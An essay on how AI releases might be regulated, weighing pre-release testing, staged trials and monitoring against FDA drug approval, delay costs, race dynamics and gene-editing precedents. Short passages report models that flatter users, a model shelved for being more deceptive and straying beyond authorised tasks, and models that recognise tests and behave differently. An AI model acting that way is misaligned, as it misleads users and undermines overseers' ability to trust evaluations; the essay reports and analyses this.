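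OpenAI learned quickly from use, and could withdraw the model easily because it ran on OpenAI's own computers. But the harm was foreseeable. Kolt had already cited research showing that more powerful models were more likely to reinforce their users' preferences. OpenAI could have tested for this, and afterwards promised to do so. The small trial failed because it measured whether people enjoyed the product, and their satisfaction was part of the problem, as with the pupil who likes an AI tutor and never learns to write. Slightly less obvious flattery might have lasted for months.

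Tests have also stopped a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Nobody knows how much harm this prevented, because the public never used the model. This makes successful tests harder to count than failed ones, which make the news.

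A test that finds a danger is usually more informative than one that finds none. More than a year after GPT-4's release, the economist Noah Smith doubted in Noahpinion's *How I would regulate AI* that anyone knew whether the model could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. He expected laws requiring companies to vouch for their models to produce worthless assurances. Tests of Mythos have since shown that developers can discover a dangerous ability before release, though they still cannot prove that a model has no others.

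Simple statistics explain part of the difficulty. Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a model and see no dangerous answer. They can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above the *r* that solves

*(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n*

If an AI product gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million public conversations a day would produce 30,000 dangerous answers a day. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and if they don't, even a million of them may reveal little about the true rate.

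The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result may partly reflect behaviour that appears only in tests. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations reduces this problem by making tests more realistic.

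### Can ignorance be a reason for caution?

Howell argues that because of people's ignorance, governments should prepare to repair harm instead of trying to prevent it, but the same ignorance can support the opposite conclusion. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that when a technology carries more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, a government may choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without waiting for precise probabilities. Governments already act on rough estimates in responding to pandemics and climate change.

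The rule applies only to risks that are more than trivial, so it avoids the usual objection that it would forbid anything with a one-in-a-million danger. But judging whether a risk is more than trivial requires a rough probability, so Tokson's argument applies to uncertainty but not to complete ignorance. He suggests estimating the probability by multiplying the chances of each step to disaster. Suppose the chance of building superintelligent AI is 50%, the chance that its goals then conflict with human interests is 20%, and the chance that this leads to extinction is 10%. The product is 1%. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. Under Jones's models, the recommended policies are very different at the two ends of that range.

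Kolt's position is more moderate. He would keep comparing costs and benefits but give the worst outcomes more weight. A separate AEI analysis also counts the worst outcome of not releasing a product, including the benefits people never receive. For example, delaying an AI system that might find a cure for a deadly disease could itself be catastrophic.

Complete ignorance about a product's effects favors neither delay nor release, because unknown benefits are as possible as unknown harms. Croy similarly says that someone who knows nothing about the alternatives may as well choose at random. Arrow and Fisher's point about keeping options open can provide a reason for caution, since a country can end a delay more easily than it can undo an irreversible release.

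This is a good reason to release a product gradually and keep alternatives available. It is a weaker reason for compulsory tests, since nobody can test for a harm they haven't thought of. It also does not justify an indefinite ban, because people may never find out whether a product is harmful if nobody uses it.

### Matching the method to the harm

The choice is therefore easier for a particular harm than for AI as a whole. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent checks. Such a system would be most useful for effects that laboratory tests cannot show, especially if tracking began before a product was widely used. The table shows what each method can reveal if competent people carry it out and report honestly.

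| Kind of harm | Pre-release tests | Limited trial | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers | Often reveal it, but cannot prove that it is absent | Shows whether defenders can keep up | Finds abilities that testers missed, possibly after an attack |
| Product fault, such as flattery or false answers | Reveal common faults if testers look for them; miss rare ones | Reveals faults in real conversations, if researchers measure more than satisfaction | Finds obvious faults within days and subtle ones much later |
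| Misuse | Reveal the methods that testers think of | Reveals little if the developer chooses trustworthy users | Reveals new methods, but not what people do with a private copy of the model |
| Effect on habits, such as pupils' writing | Reveal very little, because they are too short | Gives the clearest evidence, if it lasts long enough and has a comparison group | Shows changes over time, but the cause is hard to establish once everyone uses the product |
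| Effect on jobs and politics | Show which tasks the product can do, but not how employers or voters will respond | Reveals local effects and misses national ones | Provides most of the evidence, often after years and with disputes about the cause |

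## The drug approval analogy, and what waiting costs

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the economist who heads the White House's National Economic Council, said that developers might have to release new AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the aim was to protect business and government networks from models like Anthropic's Mythos. Two months later an outgoing White House adviser ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

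Hassett wanted to keep dangerous models off the market, but Gans and two colleagues at the University of Toronto, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, make the drug comparison because they see official clearance as a way to reassure buyers. Suppose a good AI tutor is worth $100 per pupil, a quarter of the tutors on sale are useless, and schools cannot tell which. A school will then pay at most $75 per pupil for any of them. If it trusts a regulator to keep out the useless ones, it will pay up to $100, so the makers of good tutors gain from official clearance.

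In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, focused more on information. It valued the FDA's control over market entry because that control makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise not collect, including evidence that a product works.

### How a medicine reaches patients

A company first tests a new molecule in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to test the molecule on people in three phases.

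| Stage | Usual number of people | Average time | Share of drugs that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: how toxic is it, and at what dose? | 20 to 100, mostly healthy | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: does it seem to help patients? | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III: does it help more than a placebo or existing treatment, and what harm does it do? | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
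| FDA review of the evidence | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

The numbers of people are the FDA's typical figures. The times and success rates come from a 2021 study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. About 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market (the product of the last column), and they take ten and a half years on average. Some of the others fail for commercial reasons, such as the company running out of money.

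After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of side effects, inspects factories, and can order further trials, change the drug's label or remove it from sale. Of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one compulsory follow-up study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But companies are often slow to finish these studies. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study which found that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments five years later.

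Medicine combines assessment before release, small trials that grow in stages, and a response to problems that appear once a product is on the market. Most people who want an FDA for AI are thinking of the first two.

### What strict rules cost patients

Until 1962 an American company had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period, the company could start selling. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market under the old rules. Congress nevertheless tightened the rules to require companies to prove that a drug worked and wait for explicit approval.

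Sam Peltzman, an economist then at UCLA, tried to measure the effect of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. He valued the missing drugs by what patients had been willing to pay for earlier ones. To assess the law's benefits, he looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962 and dropping them once they learned better, but he found few. He estimated that the law's net effect was a loss to patients equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on medicines.

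Critics attacked both halves of the calculation. New drugs also became rarer in countries that had not changed their laws. In a 1978 paper, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that evidence, the new rules may have doubled the cost of developing a drug, but something else explains the rest of the decline.

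Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is weaker still, because it relies on doctors noticing that a drug does nothing. The 1962 law also made the FDA re-examine the medicines it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled on most of 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for more than twenty years. A school may be no better than these doctors at noticing that its AI tutor teaches pupils nothing.

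Better evidence comes from a later change that made approval faster. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application and use the money to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Reviews that had taken about two years soon took about one. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an upper limit on the harm from faster review, they counted all the harm from drugs that were submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, which was about 56,000 years of life. The lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times that.

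The calculation leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. It is also easy to misapply to AI, because the reform shortened the time that finished applications waited for an official to read them, when nobody was learning anything about the drug, but did not shorten the trials. A government that requires AI tests should therefore hire enough people to read the results promptly, but the study gives no reason to test less.

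### What approval misses

The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 500 people has a 61% chance of including no one who is seriously harmed. If a million people then take the drug, it will seriously harm about 1,000 of them.

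Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined how often such problems appear later. Their 2017 study covered all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. About 31% had a significant safety problem within ten years, and the first appeared a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to Fricker, who reported the study for the medical news site ecancer. The FDA issued 61 boxed warnings, its most serious kind, and 59 safety communications, but only three drugs left the market for safety reasons. Regulators had usually been right to allow the drug, but they had been mistaken, or at least uninformed, about who should take it and how.

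For some drugs, the evidence takes far longer to arrive. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study estimating a 20% chance that a drug would receive a new boxed warning or leave the market within 25 years.

Patients who cannot wait often get drugs on weaker evidence. Under accelerated approval, the FDA may accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of proof that patients live longer. Of 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) later had some safety action, the first a median of 2.2 years after approval (*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*). Only two were withdrawn for safety reasons. The 69% includes milder warnings that Downing did not count, so it is not directly comparable with Downing's 31%.

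*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that studies have linked faster approval with more safety problems afterwards. Downing's results suggest that the link depends on how the time was saved. Drugs approved just before an official deadline had almost twice as many later safety problems as others, after allowing for other differences. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many. Perhaps the quick reviews were the easy cases, and reviewers ran out of time on the difficult ones.

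The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known failure. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In a 2000 trial with about 8,000 patients, those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, the manufacturer, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in September 2004, after a trial of whether it prevented growths in the bowel showed a clear increase in heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

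Wide use alone was slow to reveal Vioxx's heart attack risk because heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers. When a patient had one, the doctor had no reason to suspect the drug. Researchers found the problem by comparing similar people who did and did not take it. One such trial, with about 2,600 people, was more convincing than five years of sales to millions. Economists later used the same kind of comparison to detect Facebook's effect on students.

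### How much proof to demand

Regulators can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA worries too much about the first mistake, because people who die for lack of a good drug go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". For the same reason, an education ministry may be too slow to approve a good AI tutor.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out how strict the FDA should be for each disease. Leaving aside the people in the trial itself, their method minimises

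*expected cost = N × (p₀ × α × h + p₁ × β × b)*

*N* is the number of future patients. *p₀* is the chance that the drug is useless, *α* (alpha) is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and *h* is the harm its side effects do to each patient. *p₁* is the chance that the drug works, *β* (beta) is the chance that a working drug fails the trial, and *b* is what each patient loses by going without it. The full version adds the harm to trial participants, since about half of them get the worse treatment whether or not the drug works.

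Drug trials normally set *α* at 2.5% and *β* at about 20%, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that these figures came from other industries, particularly manufacturing quality control. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes to find better ones. The best *α* is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it in an advanced form, and 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it is 1.2%, so the usual standard is too lax there. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is a later version of the work, published in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

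Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. Under the usual standard, about one useless drug passes and ten good ones fail. If the trials stay the same size and *α* rises to 27.9%, about 14 useless drugs pass and fewer than one good one fails. The change adds about nine good drugs and 13 more useless ones, which is worthwhile if losing a good drug is at least 1.4 times as bad as approving a useless one. For a patient with months to live, it is surely much worse than that.

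In practice the FDA is stricter than these figures suggest, because it generally wants two successful trials. At the 2.5% level, a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both, and a good one has a 64% chance.

By the same reasoning, different AI products would face different standards. An AI system that designs treatments for a fatal disease should need less proof than one that writes pupils' essays, if it could harm only the patients. If it could also help someone design a pathogen, *N* in the first half of the formula includes everyone, and the standard should be much stricter. But no regulator has figures for AI comparable to the disease statistics that Montazerhodjat and Lo used.

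### Where an AI model differs from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval. They identify the conditions it needs to work, and compare medicines with frontier AI models on each one.

A regulator must first be able to define what it is approving. A drug is the same molecule after approval as before, but a company can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or let customers adapt it, and each change may alter the risks. If every change needs approval, companies can't fix faults quickly, but if none does, the model in use soon differs from the one tested. People can also put the model to new uses after approval. This happens with drugs too, since American doctors may prescribe them for purposes the FDA never approved, and about a fifth of prescriptions are of this kind. But a trained doctor makes that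 choice, whereas anyone can give a chatbot a new task.

The benefits of a general-purpose AI model are also harder to measure than those of a drug. Researchers running a cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after two years. But a general-purpose model writes software, translates letters and gives advice on divorce, so no single trial could establish whether its benefits exceed its risks. Testing is much easier for an AI product with one use. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, including software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. A ministry could similarly test whether an AI tutor improves reading, even if it did not know how to evaluate the underlying model.

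Most of a drug's harm falls on the person who takes it, and that person can weigh it against the benefit. Antibiotics are an exception, because every course slightly increases the number of resistant bacteria that other people may catch, and approval trials don't measure that. But a frontier model can harm far more people who never used it, and it can do so before release. A drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. A review just before release would not prevent such theft, so they ask whether developers should need approval for a large training run, or even for operating a large data centre.

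Trials also have to predict what happens in ordinary use. Drug trials do this imperfectly, since participants are often healthier and more closely supervised than later patients. But a drug's chemical effect on the liver doesn't depend on whether a regulator is watching, whereas AI models can learn in training to behave well during tests. Carpenter and Ezell mention further problems, such as test questions that appeared in the model's training data.

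The last difference, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the most important, is that drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. After decades of measuring liver and heart damage, they know how often it occurs and what happens to the patients next, and can work out how large a trial must be to detect it. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Testers can imagine disasters and check for them, as bank regulators do in stress tests, but Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

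They also doubt that a government could enforce the rules. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who see hundreds of figures about each bank every quarter. AI developers disclose much less, and some may move to countries with weaker rules.

### What could still carry over

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. They think a regulator's power to refuse approval changes how companies behave long before the regulator makes a decision. A drug company runs more tests than it otherwise would, in the way the regulator prefers. It also wants a good reputation with the FDA, because most of its future profit depends on drugs that still need approval. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since each expects to earn more from its next model than from its current one.

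Some practical conditions also favour requiring approval before release. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators can notice it, and the cost keeps the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training methods could change this.

They recommend starting with lighter rules and learning from them, and the FDA's history supports this. In 1906 the US government could only inspect medicines and remove bad ones after they went on sale. It began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists learned how to run clinical trials. European countries began with weaker rules and later moved towards the American ones, although people often expect countries to compete by lowering their standards. AI regulators could start by requiring registration and accident reports, and use these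 to find out which tests predict real harm.

The obvious problem is that this took most of a century in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst risks may call for strict rules from the start, because a society may not recover from the accident it would have learned from.

Critics also object that AI models become outdated too quickly for drug-style approval. In Downing's study, the FDA's review took a median of 311 days, after years of trials. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within six to twelve months, so a 311-day review might have ended after Mythos had lost its lead.

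The objection is a convincing reason not to copy the drug timetable, but it doesn't rule out shorter tests. A laboratory needs only days or weeks to check whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Since 2024, FDA guidance has also let the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future updates, and any update within the approved plan needs no new application. For slow effects such as those on pupils' writing, a ministry could study many AI tutors together over three years. Each version would last only months, but different versions might encourage similar habits.

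Regulators could also control how fast use grows instead of making a single decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, adapt their sandbox proposal to companies that learn over time as well as by expanding. In that case, the regulator limits how much a company may expand in a given period. This rule needs no final approval, so it suits products that never reach a final version.

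### What a delay costs

How much benefit is lost by delaying an AI product depends on whether users later catch up. Suppose the benefits of AI double every year. If a country misses the first year but then gets the same benefits it would have had without the delay, it loses only 3% of the total over five years, because most of the benefit comes later. If the delay pushes every later improvement back by a year, the country loses 52%. Holding back one version of an AI tutor for review is more like the first case, provided that research continues during the review, while a general halt to research is more like the second.

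Even a 3% loss can be serious if it falls on people who cannot wait, because someone who dies before a treatment arrives gains nothing from a better one five years later. In Jones's models, it is worth taking larger risks for AI that saves lives than for AI that mainly raises incomes.

Delay is costly for developers because a frontier model has little time to earn back its cost. Suppose a model makes nearly all its money in the twelve months before something better appears. A three-month review that applied only to that model would cost its developer about a quarter of that income. The same delay would cost the maker of a medicine with twelve years of patent protection about 2%, and American law lets drug companies recover part of the patent time they lose to testing and review. But if every developer must wait three months, each model's successor also appears three months later, so the developer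 still gets most of its twelve months. Developers would therefore lose much more from a rule that their competitors can avoid.

Long tests can also change what companies invent. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) that companies ran fewer trials of treatments for early-stage cancer, where it takes many years to show that patients live longer, than for advanced cancer, where trials can show results sooner. If every AI tutor needed a three-year study, some developers would probably make products for office workers instead.

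A company's eagerness to release a product is poor evidence of the product's benefits. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In their model, if the market is large enough, companies race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

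### When waiting is cheap

Fast growth in computing power can reduce the losses from delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months. The developer first spends some time on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule with every step equally late. If it starts a year late, it has four times as much computing power at each step as it would have had on the original schedule. Research that would have taken half of its computing power now takes one eighth, and it can use the rest for customers or more safety work.

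In Gan's main scenario, the cheapest such plan delays development by seven and a half months and costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years of service. If safety research is much less productive than expected, the plan needs more of it and costs customers 13%. They then get nothing of value for the first two years, but the chance of permanently losing control over AI falls from 75% to 8%. These probabilities rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A reader who thinks the original risk is 1% will find the delay much less attractive.

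Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling even if the developer sells very little. A company with almost no customers for two years might not be able to pay for that without money from investors or a government, so the argument works better for a delay of months than for one of years. Acemoglu and Lensman reached a similar conclusion about growth and patience, but their reason was that a more powerful technology could do more damage.

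### Rivals who do not wait

The usual political argument against delay is that another country will go ahead. In September 2026 President Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to give up the American lead over China (PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped entirely.

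Gan uses that year as a deadline. In the model, development takes 18 months at full speed, so with a year's delay it can take up to 30. Keeping the monthly risk below a fixed limit takes at least 17.2 months of full-time safety research, if that research is as productive as expected. If it is less than 57% as productive as expected, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could both limit the risk and keep the lead. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

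But a review before release, unlike a halt in development, lets the developer use the model internally and work on the next one while officials test it. The government can use it too, and so can selected companies, as happened with Mythos. The country loses sales and some of the benefits of wide use, but its best models remain as good as before. A 311-day review would still do real damage, because foreign companies would win customers during that time. Even if all progress stopped during testing, a four-week review would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of four to eight months.

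The direct expense of safety rules seems small by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current proposals would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. A developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. This answers the complaint that the rules are expensive, but a cheap test can still take a long time. Writing for Lawfare in May 2026, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Michael Tokson reject the idea of a race that a country must win no matter what. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff thinks that governments can correct rules that turn out too strict, while the results of rushing may be permanent (*The AI arms race is putting safety last*, 2026). Excessive rules can also do lasting harm, because foreign customers who have switched to a Chinese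 product may not come back, but that harm is hardly on the scale that worries Rogoff.

Rivals may also hold back for their own reasons. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country behind in a risky technology will not use it before catching up if the country is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. A pause by the leader is more dangerous if the rival is both hostile and capable.

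In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that watch each other's progress, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed. If either company's AI gets ahead of it, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If racing at full speed raises each company's profits by 4% a year and safety research moves half as fast, staying level with safety research raises profits by 2% a year without the risk. Both companies would then be better off if both held back, provided that racing carries a constant risk of disaster of more than 2% a year.

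Each company might still be tempted to race ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that both race if the risk is low, and both hold back if it is high, even without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. The companies count only their own lost profits, so a society that also counts the victims would want them to hold back at a much lower risk.

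Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide what they have built, because one can gain a long lead before the other finds out. A compulsory review could help by revealing models to the government before release. But if the review takes months and its results are kept from competitors, it lengthens the time between building a model and releasing it, which gives a company that abandons restraint a longer lead.

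## The gene-editing analogy, and whether a release can be undone

Geneticists have twice held back a technique before it had harmed anyone. In 1974 they paused some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In 2015 an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. People who want AI to advance more slowly cite these cases as proof that society can restrain a powerful technology before a disaster.

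Few economists compare AI to gene editing. Among those who do, Acemoglu develops the comparison most fully, in a column The Manila Times carried in July 2026. Gans mentions human cloning, stem-cell research and experiments that make viruses more dangerous as work that regulation has slowed. But he thinks the harms people now expect from AI, such as lost jobs and misinformation, are closer to those of the internet. Eric Maskin mentioned gene editing only briefly in the Clark Center poll. Doctors and lawyers use the comparison more often. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, cites heritable gene editing as a red line that regulators and scientists have already drawn.

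Acemoglu discusses designer babies, children whose genes have been edited for health, looks or intelligence. He would allow such editing, since parents already vaccinate their children and screen pregnancies for disease, but would require stricter tests than the FDA's. He would also forbid private sale, so that any edit that proved safe and useful would be available to everyone. He considers this feasible because scientific academies and the FDA have already issued guidance that most geneticists accept. By contrast, he writes that AI has "no equivalent bodies" and that the new AI safety institutes lack the authority to influence the industry.

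His testing standard would be very hard to meet. The first human trial of a heritable edit is the birth of a child who will carry it for life. Researchers can first test the edit in animals and in human embryos that they never implant, but they would have to wait sixty years to learn how it affects a sixty-year-old.

### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on a few kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins DNA from different organisms. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that they did not already have.

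The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules that became stricter with the risk. Riskier experiments would need better sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would not yet attempt the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

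The biochemist Dana Carroll attended Asilomar and, four decades later, the first two summits on human gene editing. In *Rewriting Nature*, Carroll (2022) recalls that scientists in 1975 had little idea what might go wrong, and people began to imagine hybrid organisms escaping and causing havoc. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, banned the research in 1976 and lifted the ban six months later.

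Experiments then settled much of the argument. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and reported in 1979 that the mice rarely caught the virus. The NIH loosened its rules in stages and by the early 1980s had exempted most experiments. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

According to Quartz, Berg later wrote that researchers had worked with recombinant DNA ever since without any major reported incident. This is weak evidence that the pause prevented anything, because the good record continued after NIH relaxed the rules, so the experiments were probably never as dangerous as people had feared. But the pause did little harm, and researchers could investigate the danger in a laboratory. The 2023 letter on AI called for a pause of similar length but named no experiment that developers could use to decide when to resume.

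### Treatments that end with the patient

Doctors already edit the genes of living patients. Most of these treatments change blood, eye or liver cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Companies must take the treatments through the usual drug trials. Sherkow (2019), in *Controlling CRISPR Through Law*, points out that the FDA rejected older gene therapies for decades despite their promise. The first treatment based on CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, reached American patients in December 2023. It treats sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Of the 31 trial patients researchers had followed for long enough, 29 had gone at least a year without a severe attack.

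The FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after such treatments because harm can take years to appear. In trials in Paris and London that began around 2000, doctors used a virus to carry a working gene into the blood stem cells of 20 boys born without a functioning immune system. The treatment worked for most of the boys, but five developed leukaemia two to six years later because the virus had switched on a gene that promotes cancer. Doctors stopped using that virus and designed safer ones, and the harm, though terrible for five families, did not spread beyond them.

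### The children born in 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), he added CRISPR to the eggs along with the sperm to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV normally needs to infect a cell. He wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine, and China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

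Acemoglu notes that losing CCR5 seems to make people more vulnerable to other infections, such as West Nile virus and influenza. Some people in northern Europe lack the gene naturally, but Carroll suspects that their other genes have adapted to the loss, while a Chinese child's genes may not have. As of 2022, Carroll had seen no report on the children's health.

The rule He Jiankui broke was less strict than Acemoglu suggests when he says that the 2015 summit took a hard line against heritable editing. The summit's statement, reprinted in The New Atlantis' *Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering*, set two conditions under which doctors might go ahead. The organisers of the 2018 summit condemned the births in China but still expressed optimism that heritable editing could one day become acceptable.

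The bar on heritable editing has held fairly well since then. No country allows it, and 70 have laws against it, according to The Guardian (2026). Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that the country's research ethics council included a section on it in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. The council is now consulting the public. But the rules did not stop He, who worked in secret, and the few foreign scientists who knew of his plans had not raised the alarm publicly. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before anyone tries again.

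### The crops that Europe kept out

Critics of precaution also draw on genetics, citing genetically modified crops. American farmers began growing modified soya and maize on a large scale in 1996, while most European countries kept such crops out of their fields. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies used this difference to compare disease rates in North America and western Europe, and found no sign that modified food had done harm. It did find that some weeds had become resistant to the weedkillers that farmers spray on these crops. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%.

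Critics most often mention Golden Rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. They assumed the rice was ready by about 2002, but the first version provided little vitamin A and breeders later struggled to match the yields of local varieties, so caution caused only part of the delay. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

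Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, thinks genetically modified crops could cause global "ruin", a loss from which nobody recovers. According to Quillette (2017), he would avoid them at all costs until someone proves them safe beyond doubt. Thirty years of harvests can rule out common harms but not a very rare catastrophe, so his rule would probably forbid the crops forever.

John Cochrane draws the opposite lesson in an essay that names Acemoglu as an example of the thinking he rejects. *Cochrane's Law*, a blog post about the essay, reports his view that the real biological danger was manipulated viruses, not modified maize. He concludes that people who regulate in advance tend to worry about the wrong thing, and that most regulation follows experience. His example fits poorly with that conclusion, because Berg's colleagues had worried about exactly that danger, a manipulated virus, in 1971.

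The argument for keeping options open depends on a delay being easy to end, and the history of genetically modified crops shows that it is not always easy. NIH could relax its recombinant DNA rules within a few years because the scientists who had asked for caution also ran the tests and accepted the results. In Europe, campaigners, supermarkets and farm ministries had all taken sides on the crops, and test results changed few minds. An AI rule that begins as a temporary precaution could be relaxed after testing, or it could stay in place whatever the tests show.

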